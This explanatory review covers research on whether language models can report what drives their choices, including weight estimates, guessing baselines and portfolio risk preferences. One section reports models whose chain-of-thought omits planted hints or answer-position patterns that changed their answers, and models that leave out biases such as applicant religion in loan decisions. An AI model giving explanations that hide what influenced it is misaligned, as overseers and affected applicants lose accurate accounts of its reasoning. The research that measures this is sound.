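# Whether Language Models Can Report the Priorities That Guide Their Choices

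## Attributes, weights and two ways to find a preference

People now use large language models to make choices as well as to write. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) lists negotiation, lending and household saving among the decisions they delegate. Nobody can specify every trade-off in advance, so the model's own preferences determine the choices that instructions leave open. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups measured these preferences by giving models many small, artificial choices, then checked whether the models could describe what guided them.

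One such choice is between two drugs. The format comes from *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026), though this pair of drugs is invented. The model is prompted to pick the drug that best improves patients' outcomes over five years.

| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | high | medium |
| Adherence (how reliably patients take it) | medium | low |
| Safety | medium | high |
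| Durability (how long the effect lasts) | low | medium |

Neither drug is plainly better. Freedman and Toni kept only pairs in which each option beats the other on at least one attribute, and they chose names and objectives vague enough that no answer counts as correct. Suppose the model chooses A and, when asked for the most important attribute, names efficacy. The questions are what led it to choose A, and whether it can report that accurately or only produced a plausible reason.

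An attribute is a feature on which the options differ, such as safety or price. An attribute weight is a number that measures how strongly a difference in that attribute affects the choice. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) give the example of a condo buyer, who must decide, explicitly or not, how much square footage, ceiling height and a walkable neighbourhood should count. A model has a priority when it tends to give one attribute more weight than another. The priority is probabilistic if it makes a choice more likely without guaranteeing it, and local if researchers have shown it for only one kind of decision. For example, a model that puts efficacy above safety when choosing drugs may not make a similar trade-off when choosing software. The driver is the attribute that contributes most to a particular choice.

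### Asking and watching

A stated preference is what a model says it prefers or considers important. A revealed preference is what a researcher infers from the model's choices.

Both terms come from economics, but economists draw the line between them differently. Fiebig and Yoo, in *Econometrics of Stated Preferences*, define stated preference data as records of what people say they would do in a hypothetical but realistic situation, and revealed preference data as records of what people chose in actual markets. Economists long distrusted stated preference data. In 1931 the psychologist Leon Thurstone proposed asking people how many pairs of shoes would make up for the loss of two hats. Wallis and Friedman dismissed the idea in 1942, arguing that experiments could hardly reproduce the conditions of a real market (Ben-Akiva, McFadden and Train, *Foundations of Stated Preference Elicitation*,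 2019). Paul Samuelson had already gone further in 1938, proposing to define preference by choice, without reference to mental states. Most economists did not follow him that far, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) notes. Most treat a choice as evidence of a preference that is distinct from the choice.

The drug question yields stated preference data by the economists' definition, since no patient takes either drug. Research on language models mostly uses the terms differently, to distinguish general principles from choices in particular cases. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) defines a model's stated preference as the general principle it endorses when asked directly, and its revealed preference as the principle implied by its choices in concrete scenarios. In a blog post, Nottingham lists game-like environments and logs of real conversations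 as alternatives to written scenarios. These would come closer to what economists mean by "revealed".

The looser usage still has a precedent. Early market surveys asked people to rank attributes by importance, but Ben-Akiva and colleagues judge these answers unreliable for predicting demand. In the 1980s researchers began asking people to choose from menus of described products, which worked better. So researchers knew that people's stated priorities can differ from their choices long before anyone looked for the same gap in language models.

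An apparent gap between stated priorities and choices also turns up among people who rate AI systems. Chen (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared how important 1,396 people said seven attributes of a chatbot's response were with their ratings of 29,347 responses. If other people saw a model as strong on an attribute, raters who cared more about that attribute tended to score its responses higher. There was no such link when Chen measured the attribute by a single feature of the text. Part of the apparent gap therefore depended on how Chen measured the attributes. The drug format avoids much of this problem because the experimenter sets the level of each attribute and prints it in the question.

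### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software then samples the next token, meaning that it draws one at random according to those probabilities. In a forced choice, the prompt allows only the listed options. If the model must reply with a single letter, one draw determines its choice. If it writes out some reasoning first, every token of that reasoning is sampled too.

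A setting called temperature controls how much chance there is. The software divides every score by the temperature before it computes the probabilities. Take a score for "A" that is 0.5 above the score for "B", with no other token in contention. At a temperature of 1 the model answers A about 62% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5 it answers A about 73% of the time, and as the temperature approaches zero it practically always does. (Buchanan and Foster prove that this rule is mathematically equivalent to a standard economic model of human choice.)

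Researchers cannot always turn the randomness down. Anthropic's *Migration guide* for developers says that Claude Opus 5 rejects any request with a non-default temperature. In the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user of OpenAI's models posted an error message showing a similar restriction. If the model's scores are also hidden, the practical way to estimate a probability is to ask the same question many times and count the answers.

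Layout also adds variation. Freedman and Toni gave a model each problem twelve times, sampling three answers for each of four arrangements of the same two options. Two answers to the same problem picked the same option about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips. If every problem were equally lopsided, 73% agreement would correspond to a split of roughly 84 to 16 in favour of one option.

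### The logistic choice model

Since the answers vary, researchers look for weights that account for the odds of an answer and do not expect a rule that settles each one. The usual tool is the logistic choice model:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ

Here p is the probability that the model chooses A, each d is the difference between A and B on one attribute, and each w is that attribute's weight. The left-hand side is the log-odds of A. It is zero when the two options are equally likely, positive when A is more likely and negative when B is. If the sum is S, then p = 1 / (1 + e^(−S)).

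Freedman and Toni code low, medium and high as −1, 0 and 1, so a difference can run from −2 to 2. They know the differences because they wrote the questions, and they observe the choices. Logistic regression then finds the weights that make those choices most probable. The result is a behavioural model, a simple statistical approximation of the language model's choices. It may or may not resemble anything inside the network, and Freedman and Toni say they do not treat it as ground truth.

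The size of a weight depends on the attribute's unit. The weight on price, for example, will look tiny per dollar and large per thousand dollars. The procedure in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) therefore divides each difference between the options by the attribute's full range before fitting the weights. It also uses the model's choice probabilities instead of single answers, because a 98% preference for A carries more information than a 52% preference, even though both would usually produce the same answer.

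Many versions of the equation add a constant for a lean towards A or B that has nothing to do with the attributes. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) supports including it, reporting such a lean in all the models whose choices it analyses. The paper also finds sensible weights for these models, positive for desirable attributes such as a view and negative for price. Freedman and Toni include the constant and also show every pair in both orders, so that each drug profile appears equally often as A and as B.

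The weights for the drug pair, like the drugs themselves, are invented. They are 1.2 for efficacy, 0.4 for adherence, 0.8 for safety and 0.3 for durability, with no bias towards either letter. Multiplying each weight by the difference between the drugs on that attribute gives the attribute's contribution to the choice. The last two columns show what happens if drug A's safety drops from medium to low and nothing else changes.

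| Attribute | Weight | Difference (A minus B) | Contribution | Difference, A's safety low | Contribution, A's safety low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 1.2 | +1 | +1.2 | +1 | +1.2 |
| Adherence | 0.4 | +1 | +0.4 | +1 | +0.4 |
| Safety | 0.8 | −1 | −0.8 | −2 | −1.6 |
| Durability | 0.3 | −1 | −0.3 | −1 | −0.3 |
| Sum | | | +0.5 | | −0.3 |
| Chance of choosing A | | | about 62% | | about 43% |

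In the original pair, the contributions add up to 0.5 and the model chooses A about 62% of the time. Efficacy contributes most to A, so it is the driver. When the safety gap doubles, the sum falls to −0.3 and the chance of A falls to about 43%, so the model is now more likely to choose B, and safety is the driver.

No weight changed between the two cases. Efficacy still counts for one and a half times as much as safety, step for step. (The arithmetic does assume that two steps count exactly twice as much as one, and that no attribute alters the effect of another. Real choices need not be so tidy.)

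### Weights are general, drivers are not

A weight describes a whole class of choices, while a driver belongs to a single case, so even the attribute with the smallest weight can be a driver. For example, with the same invented weights, the two drugs could tie on efficacy and safety, with A one step better on adherence and B two steps better on durability. Adherence then contributes +0.4 and durability −0.6, so durability is the driver and the probability of choosing B is 55%.

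Chance also makes the driver ambiguous. In the original pair, the language model still picks B about 38% of the time. Suppose it picks B and names safety as its reason. Whether that report is correct depends on how the driver is defined. In their main results, Freedman and Toni define it as the attribute that most strongly supports the option the behavioural model predicts. Here that option is A, so the driver is efficacy and the report is counted as wrong. In some of their further analyses, they start from the option the language model actually picked, which makes safety the driver and the report correct. Both rules are reasonable, but readers need to know which one was used to calculate an agreement rate.

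The experiments also differ in what models have to report. Freedman and Toni ask the model for a choice and "the single most important attribute for that choice". Plunkett and colleagues ask the model how heavily it weights each of five attributes, then compare its answers with weights estimated from many choices.

A model could do well at one of these tasks and badly at the other. If it named efficacy every time, it would be right about its largest weight but wrong about the driver once the safety gap widened. A model that named every driver correctly might still report inaccurate weights, for example that efficacy counts three times as much as safety when it counts one and a half times as much. The percentage of drivers named correctly and the correlation between reported and estimated weights are therefore not directly comparable, even though papers describe both as measures of how accurately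 models report their own reasons.

Whichever question the researchers ask, the comparison has three possible results. First, the choices may be arbitrary with respect to the attributes. Weights fitted to one batch of questions then will not help predict the next batch, and the model has no priorities to report. (A model that always answered "A" would be perfectly predictable but would still have no priorities among drugs.) Second, the model may have probabilistic local priorities. The weights then predict new choices of the same kind fairly well, but the model's own account of its weights or drivers only partly matches them. Third, the model may be able to articulate its priorities, so that its reports match its choices across cases, including cases where the driver is not the obvious one.

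Freedman and Toni put the models they tested in the middle position. Whether that position counts as belief depends on what beliefs are, which philosophers dispute. Articulation is also harder to establish than a high agreement rate suggests, because anyone can guess that efficacy matters in a drug, and a model that repeats this guess will often be right about itself by accident.

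## Drugs, policies and software: the reason a model names against the reason its choices show

Freedman and Toni asked models to choose between two options and name the attribute that mattered most. The models named the attribute estimated to have driven their choices 61% of the time, and Freedman and Toni conclude that models have "only limited verbal access" to what drives their decisions. But a model might also reach 61% by reading the question and guessing. The paper does not report how often guessing would succeed, so the score means little as a measure of self-knowledge.

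### What the models had to do

The drug question is one of three themes. In the second, the model picks the public policy that will help a community most over five years, and in the third, it picks software for a small engineering team. The policies differ in effectiveness, compliance, safety and ease of implementation, and the software options differ in capability, ease of adoption, reliability and maintainability. As with the drugs, each attribute is rated low, medium or high.

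Each theme has 400 pairs of options for estimating the weights and another 100 for testing them. Each pair appears in four arrangements, which combine two orders for listing the attributes with two ways of assigning the letters A and B. Each model setting answered every arrangement three times, producing 4,800 training answers and 1,200 test answers per theme. The eight settings are four models (GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B), each run with and without "thinking", meaning extra reasoning before the answer. All four models are small by 2026 standards.

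The model must answer in one line, giving the letter first and then the attribute, with no explanation. By the time it produces the attribute, its choice is already part of the text it is continuing, so it could find a passable reason just by checking which attributes favour that letter.

Freedman and Toni also tried a second way of asking. In a fresh conversation, they showed the same model the two options and had it score each attribute difference from 0 (no impact) to 1 (fully decisive). They didn't ask it to choose or mention that it had ever chosen. They then counted each score as positive if the attribute favoured A and negative if it favoured B. The sum gave an implied choice, and the differing attribute with the largest score was the implied driver.

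### The choices are fairly predictable

The behavioural model, a logistic choice model with one weight for each of the four attributes, predicted 80.4% of the choices on the test problems. Chance (50%) is too easy a comparison, since any sensible chooser leans towards the option that is better overall, so Freedman and Toni also tried two rules that involve no fitting. Adding up the differences with equal weights predicted 69.2% of choices, and counting how many attributes favour each option, ignoring by how much, predicted 63.4%. The fitted weights therefore improved on equal weights by about 11 percentage points.

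No formula could reach 100% accuracy, because the models do not answer consistently. If they favoured one option by 84 to 16 on every problem, as the 73% agreement between repeated answers suggests, always predicting the favoured option would be right 84% of the time. This rough ceiling would be a bit lower if some problems are more lopsided than others, though a formula that took account of layout could beat it. Freedman and Toni do not report the ceiling, but it suggests that four weights and a constant capture most of what is predictable here.

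They also checked whether the formula was too simple. One alternative lets a two-step difference count for more or less than twice a one-step difference. Another is close to a lookup table, with a separate estimate for every combination of differences, so the effect of one attribute can depend on the others. Neither predicts choices noticeably better (80.5% and 80.6%). The three versions disagree about the driver in 4% to 7% of cases in the main themes. If models name an attribute other than the driver much more often than that, the shape of the formula is unlikely to be the reason.

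Two control versions of the drugs theme replace durability with an attribute that should not matter to patients, either the symmetry of the packaging or the thickness of the label's border. The models named these attributes in 0.3% and 0.2% of answers, respectively, and the behavioural model identified them as the driver of the choice in 1.6% and 1.1% of cases. So the models are not picking words from the list at random, and their choices do not simply follow whatever attribute is in the table.

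### The named attribute matches less often

The attribute a language model named matched the driver from the behavioural model 61.0% of the time. The rate was 69.7% for policies, 57.4% for drugs and 55.9% for software. The scoring prompt, which never refers to a choice, did almost exactly as well overall, at 61.3%. These models therefore do not need to have just made a decision to identify its driver about 61% of the time.

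The scores are also flawed. If two drugs are equally safe, safety is no reason to choose one over the other and should score zero. But three of the model settings gave a positive score to about 88% of tied attributes, averaging around 0.3, compared with 0.6 for attributes that differed. These scores seem to mix how much an attribute matters in general (its weight) with how much it matters in this case (its role as driver). Freedman and Toni discard the scores of tied attributes, so this does not affect the 61.3%, but it is a reason to be cautious about what the numbers mean.

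Some of the mismatches are close calls. If efficacy contributes 0.81 to a choice and safety 0.80, it seems harsh to count "safety" as a mistake. Freedman and Toni sorted the cases by the gap between the two largest contributions to the option the model chose. The model named an attribute other than the one that contributed most in 42.0% of cases in the closest quarter and 11.0% in the clearest quarter. For the scoring prompt, the corresponding figures were 55.3% and 18.8%.

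Reordering gave twelve answers to each problem, so Freedman and Toni could take the most common choice and the most common named attribute, which should cancel out much of the randomness. This helped for choices, and the behavioural model matched the most common one in 87.0% of problems. The most common named attribute matched the driver in only 57.2%. If the mismatches were mostly random, the most common attribute should have matched the driver more often than a single answer did. It didn't, which suggests that models repeatedly name the same wrong attribute.

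Thinking made a large difference, though not always in the same direction. The figures below average Freedman and Toni's results over the three themes.

| Model | Choices predicted, no thinking | Choices predicted, thinking | Driver named, no thinking | Driver named, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 87.5% | 85.5% | 69.5% | 78.2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.6% | 80.2% | 47.8% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.4% | 81.5% | 60.3% | 69.0% |
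| Ministral-3-14B | 77.1% | 65.3% | 56.3% | 43.6% |

In every theme, three of the models named the driver more often when thinking, while Ministral named it less often. Ministral's choices also became much harder to predict. For the two GPT-5 models, thinking means moving the reasoning setting from minimal to low, but for Ministral it means swapping in a separately trained reasoning version, so the drop may have more to do with that training than with thinking. With the scoring prompt, the reasoning version's implied choice matched the behavioural model's prediction about 79% of the time, compared with only 65% for its direct choices. Its one-line answers therefore seem unusually erratic.

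To test whether the results depended on having four attributes, Freedman and Toni had GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B without thinking choose a twelve-month cyber-security plan for a mid-sized hospital. The plans differed on six attributes, including threat reduction, speed of deployment and continuity of service. The behavioural model predicted more of Qwen3-14B's choices than GPT-5-mini's (89.0% against 84.7%), but the attribute Qwen3-14B named was less often the driver (56.0% of cases against 64.4%).

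### How well would guessing do?

A guesser who sees the table and the choice, but knows nothing about drugs or the model, could pick at random one of the attributes that favour the chosen option. Freedman and Toni do not calculate how often this would succeed, so the guessing rates that follow are not theirs. These rates rest on the assumption that the levels in the questions are uniform and independent, except that each option must win on at least one attribute.

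For a given attribute, A and B can each be low, medium or high, which gives nine combinations. Three are ties, three favour A and three favour B. Four attributes therefore give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 equally likely patterns of wins and ties. The trade-off rule excludes the 31 patterns in which at least one option has no advantage on any attribute. The other 50 break down as follows.

| Attributes favouring each option | Patterns | Guess is right, if the model takes the option with more advantages | Guess is right, if the choice has nothing to do with the count |
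|---|---|---|---|
| 1 against 1, two ties | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 against 1, one tie | 24 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 3 against 1 | 8 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 against 2 | 6 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Weighted average | 50 | 59% | 77% |

In the second row, if the model picks the option with two advantages, the guesser has two attributes to choose from and is right half the time. If the model picks the option with one advantage, the guesser has only one attribute to name and is always right. If the model is equally likely to pick either option, the guesser is right three quarters of the time on average.

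So the guesser scores between 59% and 77% when the driver and the guess concern the same option. In the headline results they sometimes concern different options, because the driver belongs to the predicted option and the language model picks the other one 19.6% of the time. In those cases, guessing an attribute that favours the actual choice is always wrong. Multiplying by 0.804 to account for this lowers the guesser's score to roughly 48% to 62%. The models' 61.0% is near the top of that range.

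The counting rule helps to narrow down the guesser's score. The two options have equally many advantages in 18 of the 50 patterns, and there the rule should be right about half the time. For the rule to reach 63.4% overall, the language models must have taken the option with more advantages in about 71% of the other cases. The guesser would then score about 69% when both drivers concern the same option and about 56% on the headline measure. The second figure is probably a little too high, because the cases the behavioural model predicts correctly will tend to be those where the language model took the option with more advantages. On this estimate, the language models beat a guesser who knows nothing about them by five percentage points or slightly more.

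When only one attribute favours the chosen drug, the gap between its contribution and the next tends to be large, which makes the case a clear one. Anyone guessing the reason would also consider only that attribute. Some of the fall in disagreement, from 42.0% in close cases to 11.0% in clear ones, would therefore happen even without self-knowledge.

Results vary widely around the average, though. Each of the 24 combinations of model, thinking mode and theme has its own guessing range, which depends on how predictable the choices were. In 10 combinations, the model named the driver at a rate above its range. GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B with thinking did so in all three themes, and GPT-5-mini's best result, 85.2% for policies, is far above its range of 53% to 68%. Another 13 combinations fall inside their ranges. The last, GPT-5-nano without thinking on software, named the driver 36.8% of the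 time, when picking any advantage at random would have given at least 51%.

The hospital plans have six attributes, which leaves more room for error. The same calculation gives a range of 41% to 59%. There is no reduction this time, because Freedman and Toni defined the driver by the option the model chose. GPT-5-mini's 64.4% is above that range, and Qwen3-14B's 56.0% is inside it.

Unlike the imaginary guesser, the models probably don't name reasons at random. Two answers to the same drug, policy or software problem name the same attribute 62.4% of the time. A random guesser would repeat itself only about 43% to 56% of the time, given how often the choice itself changes. So the models favour some of the available reasons over others, but the reasons they favour are only sometimes the ones that drive their choices.

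The evidence supports the claim of partial access for some models, but not for models in general. Models that picked an option and then named one of its advantages at random could be expected to score about 61%, which is the overall rate. GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B do better than that when thinking, so their answers carry information about which advantage counted most. But a guesser who assumed that efficacy matters more than adherence would also do better than random.

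### Taking an attribute away

When the attribute a language model names differs from the one the behavioural model estimates is driving its choices, the behavioural model could be wrong. Freedman and Toni tested this by either deleting an attribute from the prompt or setting it to "medium" for both options, then asking the language model to choose again.

In the invented drug pair, the model has a 62% chance of picking A. Suppose it picks A and names adherence as the decisive reason, though adherence contributes +0.4 to A and efficacy contributes +1.2. If adherence were decisive, deleting it should turn the model against A. On these weights, deleting adherence only lowers the chance of A to 52%, while deleting efficacy lowers it to 33%.

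Freedman and Toni collected 314 mismatches from GPT-5-mini on drugs, Qwen3-14B on policies and Ministral-3-14B on software, all run without thinking. For this test, the driver belongs to the option the model chose.

| | Choice changed after deletion | Choice changed after setting both options to medium |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated driver | 59.2% (186 of 314) | 59.6% (187 of 314) |
| Named attribute | 36.0% (113 of 314) | 30.6% (96 of 314) |

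This is the best evidence in the paper that the mismatches are real. If the models' stated reasons had captured something about their choices that the behavioural model missed, deleting the attribute the models named should have had the larger effect.

It is less clear whether the named attribute had any effect. Some answers change even when the question stays the same. Across the whole experiment, two answers to the same problem disagree about 27% of the time, though the layout also varies. Freedman and Toni compare the two deletions with each other but not with a repeat of the question. The 36.0% and 30.6% might therefore be mostly noise, or the named attribute might have had a real but smaller effect.

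The same method supports the estimated weights more broadly. For drugs, GPT-5-mini's weights rank efficacy first, followed by safety, durability and adherence, and interfering with higher-ranked attributes disrupted its choices more. Setting effectiveness to medium for both policies changed 46.0% of Qwen3-14B's choices. Setting reliability to medium for both software options changed 38.0% of Ministral's.

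The reasons models named changed even more often than their choices did. In the hospital problem, setting one attribute to medium for both plans changed between 9% and 24% of choices, depending on the attribute and the model, but between 17% and 43% of the named attributes. Freedman and Toni take this as a sign that stated reasons are less stable than the choices they explain. Some difference is to be expected, because an attribute on which the plans are equal is no longer a good reason to prefer one, so a model can reasonably keep its choice but give a different reason.

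### Influences that explanations leave out

The drug prompt lets the model name only one of four attributes, so if the order of the options swayed it, it could not report it. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026) gave models more freedom. Twelve models each recommended one of five invented hotels and stated a reason, while the researchers randomised the hotels' ratings, prices, other features and positions in the list. The attributes that models mentioned most were broadly the ones that influenced their choices, with rank correlations between 0.59 and 0.85. But position in the list accounted for 4.1% of the total influence and appeared in at most 0.7% of the reasons. Conversely, whether a hotel belonged to a chain accounted for 2.0% of the influence, yet one model mentioned it in as many as 55% of its reasons.

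A similar overstatement appears in credit decisions. In *Whose Alignment?* (2026), Claude rated an applicant's status as a foreign worker as highly important in 56.8% of cases, but weights fitted to the models' decisions indicated that they relied on it less than the organisation's past policy did. How closely a model's stated reasons match what influenced its choices also depends on the task. In *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026), models recommending a financial advisor cited client features roughly in line with their measured influence, while models screening prompts for risk did so less reliably.

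Longer explanations also leave out influences. Many models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the correct answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often went on to pick that position, and their reasoning justified the answer without mentioning the pattern, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues planted hints in multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on twelve open-weight models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. By a cruder keyword count, about 87.5% of the private reasoning mentioned the hint, but only 28.6%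 of the final answers did. The rates also depend on the classification method, with three methods differing by up to 12.9 percentage points on the same 10,276 cases.

A model that always credited the hint would score perfectly on such a test. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) therefore also counted how often a model credits a suggestion that made no difference. They asked each question once with a user's suggestion and four times without it. They classed the suggestion as influential if the model followed it but gave that answer at most once without it. On their measure, always crediting, never crediting and guessing all score 0.50, and the best of eleven frontier models scored 0.66. Nine of the eleven credited at most 31% of influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini credited 71%, but also credited 65% of the suggestions that made no difference. Fine-tuning raised four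 smaller models to between 0.85 and 0.90, although Zhou and colleagues do not claim that these models learned to introspect.

An influence that a model doesn't mention can be small and still matter. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) made paired versions of job, loan and university applications that differed only in one detail, such as the applicant's gender or religion. They looked for differences that shifted decisions but that the models rarely cited as a justification in their reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants from minority religions. When religion changed the decision, the model cited it in 12.4% of responses. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a serious problem for one applicant and as acceptable for the other. An influence of this size would seldom be the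 driver in Freedman and Toni's sense, so a model could name every driver correctly and still leave it out. A bank that processes thousands of applications would still want to know about it.

Researchers disagree about how much an omission proves. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and points out that a model may mention a hint that played no part in its answer. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate the problem, but consider any notable rate of unfaithful reasoning a danger. Incomplete explanations can still be useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations of themselves help to predict their behaviour. In its breast cancer task, the explanations misled most often when the feature that changed was radiation therapy, and were not especially misleading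 about the most influential feature, the degree of malignancy.

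## Portfolios and medical diagnoses: trade-offs estimated from choices

The drug experiment rated every attribute low, medium or high, so its weights cannot show how much extra risk a model would accept for a given benefit. Measuring that requires attributes with real units, because the ratio of two weights is then an exchange rate, such as how many percentage points of return make up for a given increase in an investment's risk. Buchanan and Foster estimate this rate from choices between portfolios. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimate how much worse a model treats a missed disease than a false alarm. They also ask the model how bad it considers each error.

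### Sampling a token as noisy utility

Economists often model human choice by assuming that each option has a utility plus some random noise, and that the person takes the option with the highest total. In Daniel McFadden's version, from the 1970s, the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. Buchanan and Foster prove that sampling a token from a softmax produces the same probabilities as this model. Here, uᵢ is the logit of token i and τ is the temperature.

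1. Give every token a noisy score, uᵢ + τεᵢ. Each εᵢ is an independent draw from the standard Gumbel distribution, for which the chance of a draw below x is exp(−e^(−x)). The token with the highest noisy score wins.
2. Token i therefore wins if every other token j has εⱼ < εᵢ + (uᵢ − uⱼ)/τ.
3. Suppose that εᵢ = x. The chance that token j loses to i is then exp(−e^(−x) · e^((uⱼ − uᵢ)/τ)). Multiplying this over all the other tokens gives the chance that they all lose.
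4. The density of εᵢ at x is e^(−x) · exp(−e^(−x)). Its second factor is the term that step 3 would give for j = i, so multiplying the density by the product from step 3 completes the set. The result is e^(−x) · exp(−K · e^(−x)), where K is the sum of e^((uⱼ − uᵢ)/τ) over all tokens, including i.
5. Since x can take any value, integrate over all of them. Substituting t = e^(−x) leaves the integral of e^(−Kt) from zero to infinity, which is 1/K.
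6. Multiplying the top and bottom of 1/K by e^(uᵢ/τ) gives e^(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(uⱼ/τ), which is the softmax formula.

In this picture, temperature sets the size of the noise. At a temperature of 1, the difference between two Gumbel draws has a standard deviation of about 1.8, so the noise often outweighs a logit gap of 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the noise disappears, and the choices show which option ranks first but not by how much.

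The proof works for any set of logits, including those of a model that favors whichever option is labeled A, regardless of its content. It lets researchers treat logits as utilities, but they still have to test empirically whether those utilities depend on what the options contain.

### Reading the utilities of open models

Economists can't observe a person's utilities directly, so they infer them from choices and have to make assumptions about the noise in those choices. Open-weight models have public parameters, so a researcher can run one once and read the logits for "A" and "B" before any sampling takes place.

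When A is portfolio X and B is portfolio Y, a model might give "A" a logit of 18.0 and "B" a logit of 16.0. This gap of 2.0 means it would answer A about 88% of the time. With the portfolios swapped, the logits might be 17.5 for "A" and 16.5 for "B", a gap of 1.0. The model would still favor A, choosing it about 73% of the time, even though A is now portfolio Y. If being listed first adds the same amount to the gap in both orders, that amount is half the sum of the gaps, or 1.5, and the preference for X is half their difference, or 0.5. Without the position effect, the model would choose X about 62% of the time.

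Buchanan and Foster make this correction for all their open models. For the proprietary models, they sampled 20 answers per layout for each pair used for estimation, which is much less precise. If the true rate is 62%, the standard error from 20 answers is about 11 percentage points.

### Return against risk

The prompt describes each portfolio by its expected return, μ, and its standard deviation, σ, which measures how widely returns spread around the average. In one pair, the first portfolio has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and the second has an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%. The model must reply with a single letter. There are 170 portfolios, with expected returns from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%.

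Buchanan and Foster assume that the value of a portfolio is V = μ − β(σ² + μ²), and that the log-odds of choosing A are κ(V_A − V_B). Here β is the exchange rate between return and risk. When β is zero, only the expected return matters, and the higher it is, the more expected return it takes for a model to choose a riskier portfolio. κ measures how strongly a difference in value affects the choice. Doubling κ makes a model choose the higher-valued portfolio more consistently, but doesn't change which portfolio that is.

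Before estimating β, the researchers tested whether the models' choices were consistent enough for the estimate to be meaningful. They used seven open and five proprietary models, all without extended reasoning and well below frontier models in capability. Scores range from 0 to 1.

| Test | What a perfect score requires | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | All the probability goes to the listed letters | 0.758 | 1.000 |
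| Monotonicity | A portfolio with more return and less risk is the likelier choice | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | If X beats Y and Y beats Z, X beats Z | 0.857 | 1.000 |
| Continuity | As a portfolio gradually improves from worse than a reference to better, preference crosses over | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Two identical portfolios are equally likely choices | 0.000 | 0.836 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a portfolio worse than both others leaves the odds between them unchanged | 0.122 | 0.920 |

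Some of the perfect scores are on tests that are easy to pass. Almost any chooser that responds smoothly to the numbers would pass the continuity test, and monotonicity requires little more than favoring higher return and lower risk. Transitivity is more demanding, because each comparison comes from a separate prompt and the softmax does not force the answers to agree. On transitivity, eleven of the twelve models scored at least 0.957, and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857.

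The two weak tests vary greatly between models, as do the estimates of κ and β.

| Model | Reflexivity | Independence | κ | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.001 | 0.322 | 0.632 | 0.003 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.014 | 0.644 | 0.311 | 0.003 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.000 | 0.122 | 1.482 | 0.004 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.088 | 0.824 | 0.098 | 0.011 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.797 | 0.327 | 0.249 | 0.008 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.920 | 0.039 | 0.009 |
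| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.269 | 0.763 | 0.162 | 0.005 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.072 | 0.498 | 0.393 | 0.004 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.000 | 0.503 | 0.284 | 0.005 |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 0.301 | 0.381 | 0.007 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.008 | 0.586 | 0.488 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.000 | 0.802 | 1.044 | 0.004 |

Every model is risk-averse, but to different degrees. By the formula, if the standard deviation of a portfolio with a 10% return rose from 30% to 35%, the return would have to rise to about 11.1% for Qwen 3 8B to accept the added risk, and to about 15.2% for Ministral 3 8B. Some of the caution may come from training. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 models and found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty makes them more risk-averse.

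The formula explains 89% to 98% of the variation in the open models' corrected logit gaps on pairs that Buchanan and Foster selected to make the estimates as precise as possible. On random pairs it explains 48% to 71%, although β changes little. The exchange rate is therefore a reasonable summary, but the formula leaves out much of what affects these models' choices.

### Position and the added worse option

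A reflexivity score near zero means that a model offered the same portfolio under both letters almost always picks the same letter. Buchanan and Foster say in their main results that this has no economic consequence, since the portfolio is the same either way. Their appendix shows that position also matters when the portfolios differ. They counted how often the seven open models picked the same letter in both layouts and so chose different portfolios.

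Position never decided the choice in the 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It decided the choice in 14% of pairs that traded return against risk, and in 42% of pairs that the fitted formula valued about equally. Random choices would appear to follow position 50% of the time. The average corrected logit gap was 6.1 in the first group, 4.2 in the second and 1.8 in the third, so position decided more choices as the preference got weaker.

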